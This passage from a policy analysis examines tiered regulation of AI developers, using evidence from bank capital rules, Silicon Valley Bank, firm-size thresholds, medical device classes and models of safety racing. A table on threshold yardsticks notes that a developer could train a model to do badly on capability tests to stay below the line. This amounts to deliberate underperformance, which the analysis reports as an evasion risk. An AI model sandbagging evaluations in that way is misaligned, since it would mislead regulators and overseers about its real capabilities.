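For 1.3 million of the UK mortgages, Benetton and colleagues could see which borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. They used this to check whether own-model lenders charged less because they had picked better borrowers. Among the safer mortgages, borrowers from own-model lenders were more likely to be in arrears after the change than those from standard-route lenders, relative to the pattern before it and on larger mortgages. A lender rarely loses much on a mortgage for half a home's value, so this doesn't make own-model lenders unsafe, but it doesn't support the idea that approved lenders were more careful.

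German business loans provide stronger evidence. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that moved their loans to the own-model route in stages. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the own-model route defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard route, yet carried lower risk weights.

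Banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the own-model route, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the model estimates reported to the regulator. An unexpected recession could explain the models' errors, but it can't easily explain the higher rates. The approved banks also expanded at the expense of smaller banks that had stayed on the standard route.

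Large banks therefore chose the upper tier and benefited from it, and in Germany their loans were riskier than they reported. Banks had an incentive to underestimate risk because a lower estimate reduced their capital requirement, and they produced the estimate themselves. Feess and Hege (2004), in *The Basel II Accord*, had predicted that banks using their own models would hold safe loans if they were well capitalised or had little to gain from risk, but approval to use those models doesn't guarantee either condition. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited the benefit by revising its rules so that a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives.

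### Assigned tiers and Silicon Valley Bank

American regulators relied more on assigned tiers. They planned to require only the largest banks to use their own models, while the others could keep the old rules, which required 4% capital for every home mortgage. A Federal Reserve Board paper on the plan noted that lower capital requirements might let the banks that switched undercut the rest.

A later dispute concerned where to draw the line between tiers. After the 2008 crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks objected. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), told the Senate that the threshold would divert his bank's resources from lending to compliance. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which stricter rules to keep for banks above $100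 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest duties to most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

SVB's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to withdraw their cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of all deposits, and had queued about $100 billion more in withdrawals for 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance.

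The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, and published that April, blamed the bank's managers first, but also the Fed's supervisors, who were slow to see the problems and even slower to make the bank fix them. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Finally, the review found that the 2019 tiers, along with a change in supervisory culture, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short in February 2023.

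Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, blamed poor management and supervision rather than the lighter tier. The evidence partly supports her. A 17% shortfall in a reserve meant to cover a month of stress is small next to a run that would have taken about four-fifths of deposits in two days. The stress tests that SVB would have faced under the stricter rules assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they would probably have missed its main weakness. The stricter rules would also have made SVB count about $1.9 billion of unrealised bond losses against its capital, but neither version of the rules counted another $15 billion of losses on bonds it had labelled as held to maturity.

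A bank that falls short of a legal requirement has to act early. If SVB had been required to rebuild its reserve in late 2022, it might have sold bonds and raised capital before its depositors panicked. The lighter tier seems to have removed one chance to catch the problem, while supervisors failed to use several others.

The case also shows a weakness of tiers based on size. SVB was dangerous because its depositors all worked in one industry and talked to each other, which its asset total didn't capture. It also tripled in size faster than the rules for its new tier could take effect, and its first supervisory stress test wasn't due until 2024, a year after it failed.

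### What carries over to AI developers

The sorting by size should carry over wherever AI developers can choose their tier, and the pressure on small firms may too. If certified developers can serve hospitals and banks more cheaply, uncertified ones may shift towards customers who don't ask about safety. A scheme like California's SB 813, where the upper tier brings legal protection, comes closest to this situation. The American laws that assign tiers give large developers no cost advantage for being in the upper tier.

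The German finding applies most directly to AI. Developers run many of the tests that determine how dangerous their own models look, and they profit from reassuring results, as banks did from low default estimates.

Deposit insurance gives most depositors no reason to care how their bank invests, which is one of the main reasons governments regulate bank capital. No government insures the investors in an AI developer, and they can lose everything. The result in Hakenes and Schnabel doesn't depend on insurance, since the depositors in their model have none. But it assumes that depositors can work out what a bank will do and set the interest they demand accordingly, and few buyers of AI services could adjust what they pay a developer in the same way.

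Unlike an audit or a certificate, capital provides money to cover losses. It does so whatever the cause, even if the bank and its regulator both misjudged the risk, and the owners lose their money first. An insurance policy or a bond would be a closer equivalent, but it would have to be very large to cover the billion-dollar harms that the FRONTIER Act describes.

A lender also learns within a few years what share of its borrowers defaulted, which is how Behn, Haselmann and Vig could show that the models were wrong. Estimates of everyday AI harms might eventually be checked in a similar way if developers report incidents consistently. But a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate to check an estimate against, so a developer could understate the danger for years without anyone being able to prove it.

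The last difference is the length of the record. A bank seeking approval had to show several years of data on one type of loan, and a mortgage made in 2005 is much like one made in 2010. AI developers replace their models within months, and each new one may be able to do things the last one couldn't. A certifier could learn something about how careful a company is from years of safe operation by its earlier models, but much less about the model it is about to release.

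## How developers respond to the line between tiers

A developer owes all of F as soon as it crosses a threshold, so growing just past the line can lower its profit. In Illinois, for example, the line is $500 million in yearly revenue. Suppose the upper tier's duties cost $3 million a year and the developer has a 10% margin. With revenue just under $500 million, it earns almost $50 million before its other fixed costs. With $510 million, it earns $51 million but pays $3 million for compliance, which leaves $48 million. It needs $530 million in revenue to get back to $50 million, so anywhere between $500 million and $530 million it would earn more by staying just below the line.

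The width of this range is F divided by the margin, wherever the law sets the threshold. A low threshold therefore distorts growth more than a high one, because the same range is larger relative to the developer's size.

| Threshold | Cost of the duties | Margin | Revenue at which growth doesn't pay | Range as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $3 million | 10% | $500–530 million | 6% |
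| $500 million | $1 million | 10% | $500–510 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $3 million | 50% | $500–506 million | 1.2% |
| $50 million | $3 million | 10% | $50–80 million | 60% |

The last row resembles the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, with revenue and a $1 million yearly audit both totaled over 36 months. Such a company depends on investors who hope for far more than $80 million in sales, so it is unlikely to turn customers away.

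### Would an AI developer hold back?

The range matters only if a company stays in it for long. A developer whose revenue grows 3% a year takes about two years to get from $500 million to $530 million, so it might prefer to stop at $499 million. The same step takes about four months at 20% growth and about one month if revenue doubles every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both more than doubled their revenue in a single year. The state laws also count revenue over a whole calendar year, so a company that doubles every year has only about a one-in-twelve chance of ever reporting annual revenue inside the range.

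Turning away customers to stay in the lower tier would be a poor choice for a fast-growing company. The company would save at most $3 million a year, and those customers might not come back.

The revenue threshold is more likely to influence a slow-growing, established company, such as a software firm with $490 million in revenue that is thinking of training its first frontier model. But that firm could most easily avoid the duties by keeping the model below 10^26 operations, or by not training one at all.

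### Evidence from France and the US stock market

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. Unusually many firms stay just below 50 employees and unusually few are just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

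The researchers calculated that a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour would make firms behave this way. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

These losses are a poor guide to the effects of an AI audit. A 2.3% tax on labour grows with the firm, costing the pay of about one worker at a firm of 50 and 115 workers at a firm of 5,000, so even firms far above the French line had a reason to employ fewer people. A $3 million audit, by contrast, hardly matters to a developer with $5 billion in revenue.

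Bunching just below the threshold can also be used to estimate the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose the largest developer that chose to stay below $500 million in revenue would otherwise have had $530 million. At a 10% margin, it gave up $3 million in profit, so avoiding the duties must have been worth about $3 million to it.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied this reasoning to American listed companies. Several disclosure and governance rules apply once a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold. According to Columbia Business School, companies can stay below the threshold by changing their mix of debt and shares. The researchers compared company sizes around three thresholds with sizes before the rules existed, and found significant bunching below the thresholds.

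They inferred from this a total compliance cost of 4.1% of the median company's market value. The 2024 journal version gives separate estimates for three rules, starting at 1.2%. These large costs cover anything that makes a company want to avoid the rules, which may include giving shareholders more power over managers as well as paying lawyers and auditors. The same amount of bunching can also do more or less harm, because a company that borrows instead of issuing shares damages the economy less than one that stops hiring.

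Ewens and colleagues found that the rules affected private companies' decisions to list on the stock market more than listed companies' decisions to leave it. An AI threshold might similarly discourage companies from training their first frontier model more than it leads existing frontier developers to stop training them. Researchers can't test this the same way yet, because bunching is visible only among large numbers of firms, and few companies have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

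### Which yardstick should the law use?

How developers respond also depends on what the law measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares possible metrics by when a developer can know its figure, how easy the figure is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The table rates four metrics on similar criteria, and the ratings are rough judgements.

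| Yardstick | When the developer knows its figure | Can outsiders check it? | Ways to stay below the line | Fit with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | As it makes sales | Yes, from audited accounts | Delay sales, sell through a partner, give the model away | Poor |
| AI spending | As it spends | Partly, because the company decides what counts as AI | Record AI work as other research | Fair |
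| Training compute | Before training starts | Partly, through the data centre's operator | Stop training early, build on another model | Fair, but worse as methods improve |
| Capability | After training | Yes, if they can repeat the tests | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on the tests | Best, if the tests are good |

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for basing the line on revenue. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and want start-ups to be exempt. Their best argument is that a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, while the cost of a model is hard to assign to one company. If one developer spends $40 million training a model and another spends $10 million refining it, a regulator could put the second developer's cost at $10 million or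 $50 million. They estimate that the final training run for one DeepSeek model cost under $1,000, but all the research behind it, by DeepSeek and Meta, cost closer to $1 billion.

This objection is strong against thresholds based on the cost of a single model, but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act's spending test, which counts everything a developer spends on AI development, including failed attempts.

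Revenue is a better measure of a developer's ability to pay than of the danger its models pose. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, because a small developer can build a risky model and a huge company may only be experimenting with AI.

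Developers can estimate training compute in advance, which lets them prepare for the duties but also lets them plan to stop just short of the line with little loss in performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a formula in which a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.15. By that formula, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 raises the error by only about 1.4%. A developer competing to have the best model probably wouldn't accept even that increase, but one whose planned run is close to the line might.

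Capability is the measure closest to what lawmakers worry about. But developers can test a model's final capability only after training, too late to trigger duties about how to train it, and experts don't agree on which tests to trust. A developer that runs its own tests could also understate the danger, as German banks understated the risk of their loans. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, and few visibly complied. They suggest using training compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to find the developers that deserve a closer look.

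### Ways to stay below the line

Many ways of avoiding a threshold are legal. Yew and colleagues call this behaviour "avoision" because it lies between ordinary avoidance and illegal evasion. In one of their examples, seed producers responded to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the legal definition didn't cover.

The simplest way for a developer to stay below the line is to split, so that a company with $600 million in revenue becomes two with $300 million each. The American laws try to prevent this by counting affiliates, which are companies under common control. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also does this, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its subsidiary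 directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, which Congress could fix by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

Affiliate rules don't cover independent partners. If an unrelated cloud company takes in $600 million from selling a developer's model and passes on 60% of it, the developer may record only $360 million, which is below the states' threshold. The rules can also be too broad. If a large retailer buys a small AI lab that has trained a frontier model, the retailer's sales move the lab into the states' upper tier.

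Compute thresholds have a different weakness, because a developer can stay under them by building on an existing model. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds another 5 × 10^25 of fine-tuning. If the law applies the threshold to each run separately, neither crosses 10^26, although the finished model used 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by adding the runs together.

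Counting all fine-tuning toward a model's compute total can bring harmless companies under the rules. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. By December 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If a start-up slightly adjusts a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the adjusted model's total compute is above the FRONTIER Act's line. The bill doesn't make clear whether the start-up has then "trained" a frontier model and owes a report on it.

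Pistillo and Villalobos offer a solution, written for a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Their rule would count fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several together. They reasoned that a model's error has to change by about 2% for the change to stand out from chance. Under their formula, a 2% improvement takes 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 15% is $15 million, so the rule would rarely affect a small company.

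A developer could exploit the rule by training a model with just under 10^26 operations and then adding 14%, but it would gain only that 14%. A more serious problem is that the formula, which describes what happens when a developer enlarges the original training run, is a worse guide to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, which can add specific skills with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

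Distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, is harder to count. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to a tenfold saving in compute. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would then count as 2 × 10^26. But ten is the top of the range, and in one comparison they present, the best distilled models needed only 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Multiplying every distilled model's compute by ten would therefore cover many weak models. Regulators would also have to find out that a developer had used distillation, which is difficult when another company owns the larger model.

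A developer can also train a model less and let it compute for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training. That would be far too expensive for a free chatbot, but perhaps not for someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. Developers mostly use these techniques to save money or improve their models, so using one isn't evidence that a company is trying to avoid the law.

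### Two opposite complaints

The FRONTIER Act puts a developer in its top tier only if both its revenue and its AI spending are above the line. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything. If it had less than $50 million in revenue over three years, it would be in the bottom tier and wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or an IVO. With $4 billion in revenue, it would need the framework and the audit, but still not an IVO.

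The bill has already closed part of this gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, says the earlier discussion draft used only revenue thresholds, so a rich lab with no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The reporting duties in the July text have no revenue floor. The post estimates that the top tier covers about five companies.

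The bill also has the new Under Secretary of Commerce review its thresholds at least every two years, but allows the official only to raise them. This conflicts with the bill's instruction to consider improvements in training methods, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. An official who decided that the threshold of 10^26 operations had become too high could not lower it.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made the opposite complaint in October 2026 about Anthropic's draft bill, which sets its compute line at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At chip prices where a run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million, a run of 10^25 costs about $11 million, which many start-ups can already afford.

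Sacks would be right if compute were the only test, but Anthropic's framework also has a test based on AI revenue or AI spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes this as covering a small number of companies. Baker Botts reports that the draft bill turns the framework's ideas into legislation, so the bill probably keeps the revenue or spending test. A start-up that meets that test, for example with more than $500 million in AI revenue, can afford an audit. Sacks has a better case about the long run, because a fixed dollar amount covers more companies as prices rise and the industry grows.

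King and Sacks can both be right about a fixed compute line. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross it, including some with harmless models. As training methods improve, more of the dangerous models stay below it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned about both kinds of error in its comments on the California report. It also predicted that legislators would not include a way to update thresholds unless someone pushed for it.

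### Repairs and their limits

Lawmakers could remove the unprofitable range by phasing in the duties. If F rose steadily from zero at $500 million in revenue to $3 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would add 0.6 cents in compliance costs. This would reduce the margin on that dollar from 10% to 9.4%, so growth would always increase profit. But audits are hard to phase in gradually. A more practical law might require a framework at $500 million and an audit at $600 million, which would replace one long unprofitable range with two shorter ones.

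A law can also delay the duties of a higher tier, as the FRONTIER Act does for 90 days after a developer first reaches one. A year would give a new entrant time to hire staff and find an auditor, but it would leave the fastest-growing developers without an audit while their models are changing most. Silicon Valley Bank's supervision similarly lagged behind its growth.

King would put a developer in the top tier if it crossed either the revenue line or the spending line. This would include a rich lab with no sales, but also a carmaker with $5 billion in revenue over three years that had trained one frontier model and spent little else on AI. Anthropic's framework avoids including the carmaker by counting only AI revenue, but then someone has to decide how much of the price of an office software subscription pays for its built-in chatbot, and a company near the line would want that share to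 be low. Spending alone might be a better test for the top tier, although it would still miss a follower that built a dangerous model cheaply.

Multi-year totals make it harder to escape a tier by moving a sale from December to January. The FRONTIER Act adds up 36 months of revenue and spending and checks the total every month. The long window also slows the law's response to sudden growth. A developer that begins spending $9 billion a year passes the $10 billion line after about 13 months, but it would pass a yearly threshold of $3.3 billion, the same average rate, within five. A company could also go on paying for an IVO long after its business had shrunk.

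Regular review would help only if the regulator could move the thresholds both ways, as King proposes for the compute line. He would also bring a model into scope, whatever its compute, if it scored high on government-chosen tests. The European Commission can already do something similar by designating a model below the EU's 10^25 line on other grounds, such as its number of users. The disadvantage is that a start-up can't budget for a line that may move. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this uncertainty by delaying changes until at least 180 days after publication, though a large training run may take longer to plan.

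A simulation suggests that updating thresholds isn't enough by itself to stop firms from clustering just inside them. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) models markets of 80 firms that learn which strategies are profitable. Making a rule clearer and easier for computers to apply raised the share of firms just inside the legal limit from 37% to 41%. When the regulator adjusted the rule in response to harm, that share hardly changed and harm fell by only 4%.

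Harm fell by 12% when the regulator also made its audits less predictable, without changing their average number, and could step in whenever it saw harm, even if a firm was within the limit. Most of the improvement came from the power to step in. The numbers are invented, so only the mechanism is informative. That mechanism depends on the regulator seeing harm early, which is plausible for bad advice from chatbots but not for a one-time catastrophe.

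## How tiers change the risks developers take

You can tell from a developer's tier which duties it has, but not how carefully it acts. Moving more developers into the upper tier prevents accidents only if the duties change their behaviour.

Tiers can also increase the risks developers take. Compliance takes money and staff and can shrink a small developer's profit, and a certificate sometimes reduces what a developer pays when something goes wrong. A tier can change how many rivals a developer has, and so how much it gains by releasing a model early.

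### Compliance work and safety work

A developer with a safety budget of $10 million and a new compliance bill of $2 million may pay the bill out of the safety budget. Suppose its own projects prevent $3 of harm per dollar and compliance work prevents $1. The harm it prevents then falls from $30 million to $26 million a year. If it adds $2 million to the budget instead, the total rises to $32 million. So compliance costs make a developer riskier only if its safety budget is fixed and the compliance work prevents less harm than the work it replaces. The second condition can easily fail, because an outside auditor may find a flaw that the developer's own staff missed.

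A frontier developer may be limited more by specialist staff than by money, because the people who test its models for dangerous capabilities may also have to answer the auditor's questions.

Even a developer with enough money may do too little to reduce harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells AI to a business customer and chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to reduce the actual risk of harm. Penalties depend on evidence, which comes partly from the company's openness and partly from the customer's monitoring. In the model, the company is exactly as open as the certification rule requires, and how much it reduces the risk depends on how likely it is to get caught.

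In one model's worked example, the risk of harm is 60% if the company does nothing, and removing all of it would be best for society. If the customer can't easily switch suppliers and there are no independent audits, the company cuts the risk only to 37%. Easier switching brings it to 27%, and adding independent audits brings it to zero. The parameters are invented, but the reasoning applies to any tier whose duties are mostly paperwork. Penalties tied to the harm itself work better in this model when evidence is scarce, because the company can't avoid them by being hard to inspect.

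### What a developer stands to lose

A profitable company has a reason to be careful, because an accident could end its profits. Compliance costs can weaken that reason by reducing those profits. In the certification example, a law makes every developer buy a $2 million certificate, and the yearly profit of a developer with $30 million in revenue falls from $2 million to $0.6 million. If the company is valued at ten times its yearly profit, its value falls from $20 million to $6 million.

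Suppose a small developer can save $1 million by cutting its testing short, but doing so creates a 10% chance of an accident that closes the company. Before the law, the shortcut would have cost its owners $2 million on average, so they would have refused it. The law reduces the company's profits, so the owners now have less to lose. The shortcut costs them only $0.6 million on average, and they take it. The same law makes a developer with $400 million in revenue more careful, because its margins rise by more than enough to pay for its certificate. In economic models of Basel II, a similar fall in profits leads small banks to take more risk.

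This argument assumes that the certificate's requirements allow the shortcut. It also assumes that owners value the company by its current profit, which is a poor description of AI start-ups. A start-up that loses money every year but could sell for $1 billion has a lot to lose.

A developer can also be too small to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call being "judgment-proof". Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $5 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a company with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, so the precaution saves it just $0.2 million on average. With liability alone, it would buy the precaution only if it had at least $100 million in assets.

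Compliance costs make this worse among small developers that stay in business, because the costs use up their assets. They also drive some small developers out, and the remaining companies can pay for more of the harm they cause, so the net effect could go either way. The argument requires that victims can identify the developer, sue it and win, and that its owners care little about harm they don't pay for. Nearly every company is too small to pay for the largest accidents. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risks as starting at $1 billion in damage, with no upper limit.

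### When a certificate reduces liability

Now suppose a developer has plenty of assets, and a certificate halves the damages it would have to pay. The precaution in the last example then saves the developer $2.5 million instead of $5 million. The developer would still buy the precaution for $1 million but not for $3 million, although society would gain from it at either price.

Shielding certified developers from liability reduces their care only on precautions the certifier doesn't check. There could be many of these in AI, since many audits check whether a developer followed its own plan and may miss precautions the plan leaves out. The shield also changes a developer's behavior only if the developer was worried about lawsuits in the first place. California's SB 813 would have offered certified developers some protection of this kind.

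### How a rule on one company can make another careless

Many AI products pass through two companies, one that trains a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety rule for the adapting company can make the final product less safe.

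In their model, the regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the developer decides how safe to make its AI model, and the adapting company decides how much safety to add. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. This table shows what happens if they split the revenue evenly.

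| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Adapting company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapting company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 for the developer, 0.49 for the adapting company | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapting company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

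With no rule, the developer does its share because the adapting company will add only 0.25, whatever the developer does. Under a minimum of 0.49, the adapting company must make up whatever the developer leaves out, so the developer does nothing. It loses a little revenue but saves its whole safety budget. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this example. A minimum above 0.5 raises it because it requires more than the companies would have done without a rule.

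A minimum for the developer stops it from leaving all the work to the adapting company. Setting demanding minimums for both, as in the last row, doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Each company would willingly do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, but without a rule the adapting company would break the deal once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

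The EU's high-risk rules resemble the second row in one respect. They put most of the safety work on the company that sells the finished system, while most developers of general-purpose models have to provide little more than documentation. Whether the rules backfire would depend on whether they require less than the market already provides.

The result seems to depend on when the companies negotiate. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Minimum standards never reduce safety spending in this model, whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer's formula for safety costs and the lack of competition among the adapting companies. Timing probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates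 its fees, so it can charge customers for some of the money it saves them. In Laufer's model, the companies fix the split before the developer invests, so the developer gets nothing for making the adapting company's job cheaper.

In Tsoy's model, competition among the business customers pushes safety spending above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profits, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can win business from its rivals. If there are ten agencies with moderately similar services, Tsoy's formulas imply that each chatbot gets about twice as much safety work as the industry would choose collectively. With two agencies, it gets about 15% more.

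But adding agencies also reduces each one's sales, so each can recover less money by making its chatbot safer. Each chatbot gets about a third less safety work with ten agencies than with two. The decline can reverse when there are many customers, because the provider can then spread its own safety work over all of them. Competition therefore raises safety spending compared with what a cartel would choose, but not always compared with a market that has fewer firms. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and not catastrophic risks.

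### Competitors and early release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when two rival developers will release a model before they know whether it is safe. Each can release now, or wait a period, test the model and release it later. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, its developer pays damages and withdraws it. A developer that releases first keeps more than half the market later.

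Suppose there is a 10% chance that both developers' models are dangerous, and otherwise both are safe. A safe model earns $100 million a year for whoever is in the market, and a dangerous one costs $1 billion in damages. Testing takes a year and is always accurate. A developer that releases a year before its rival keeps 65% of the market in the second year. Each developer's average profit over the two years is as follows.

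| A developer's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | $45 million | $31.5 million |
| Release now | $48.5 million | $40 million |

Releasing now pays better whatever the rival does, so both release. Each ends up with $40 million instead of the $45 million it could have had if both waited, and the public faces a 10% chance of an accident that testing would have prevented. If damages were $1.2 billion, both would wait. At $1.1 billion, each would do whatever it expected its rival to do. If both release in this case, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by the fear of missing out. They also find that a race is more likely when the two models are similar, because a developer whose own model is safe can then expect its rival's model to be safe too, and so expect competition later.

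Competition can also delay release. Suppose the chance of danger is 12%, testing misses one dangerous model in five, and going first secures only 55% of the market. Each developer would now rather let the other go first and see what happens. Both wait and earn about $22 million each, although they would have earned $28 million each by releasing together. But Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do enough damage to society, and the two periods matter about equally, the best outcome for society is that neither developer releases early.

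Their model has only two developers, so it can't show what happens when a third enters. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, allows any number of teams. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, with more safety meaning less speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the probability that this goes well equals that team's safety level.

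In the simplest case, the teams know each other's skill and consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. If the leader has a skill of 0.8 and the follower 0.5, the follower gives up all safety to try to win. The leader can choose a safety level just under 0.3, the size of its lead, and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If skill is spread evenly between zero and one, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so more teams mean less safety in this case. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

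Their paper doesn't deal with tiers, but a minimum standard is easy to add to the example. If both teams must have a safety level of at least 0.4, the follower chooses exactly 0.4 and the leader can win with just under 0.7. If only the leader must meet the standard, because the follower is in an exempt lower tier, the leader's speed falls to 0.4 and the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.1. This outcome is worse than having no rule. It happens only when the follower's disadvantage is smaller than the burden on the leader, so exempting companies that are far behind does no harm in this example.

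| Model | Who takes part | What it assumes about entry | What competition does to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | One developer and the companies that adapt its model | Either side can refuse to take part, but no rivals can enter | Not covered |
| Tsoy | One provider and a fixed number of competing customers | Nobody enters or leaves | Raises spending above the industry's preferred level, but each customer may spend less as the number grows |
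| Choi and colleagues | Two developers | "Entry" means early release | Can cause premature release or delay |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A fixed number of teams | Nobody enters or leaves once the race starts | More teams can mean more danger |

A fixed compliance cost does not determine the number of companies in any of these models. Someone who argues that audits make AI safer by reducing the number of competitors has to combine two separate theories. These fit together poorly because a fixed cost mostly removes the smallest companies, while the race depends on the gap between the leader and its closest rival.

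### Medical devices that moved to a lighter tier

The best evidence on what happens when products change tier comes from American medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device in one of three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. Class II devices usually need a lighter review that compares them with a device already on the market. Class I manufacturers generally only have to register their facilities. In an industry survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, the full Class III process cost an average of $75 million and the Class II process $24 million.

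Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared the change in outcomes for each type with the change among similar devices that had not moved. He used three comparison groups, including devices that the FDA moved later. The comparison is fairly convincing because device makers find the moves hard to predict, and innovation had followed similar paths in the moved and comparison devices beforehand.

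| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| New companies entering | Up 600%, from about one a decade per device type | Up 72% |
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| Prices of procedures that use the devices | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71%; deaths probably down too |

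The move out of Class III increased submissions of new devices by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review, compared with 50% among the most experienced. The price result is less solid than it looks because Rogers could link only 15 of the 56 device types to a medical procedure, and he used a language model to make the links. When human coders did the matching, the price drop was about 14%.

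Moving devices to Class I, which has lighter rules, made them safer. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, a company whose device had passed FDA review could often use that fact as a defence when injured patients sued. Class I devices don't go through review, so their makers lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Companies whose devices moved from Class III to Class II kept much of their protection, and the safety of those devices didn't clearly change.

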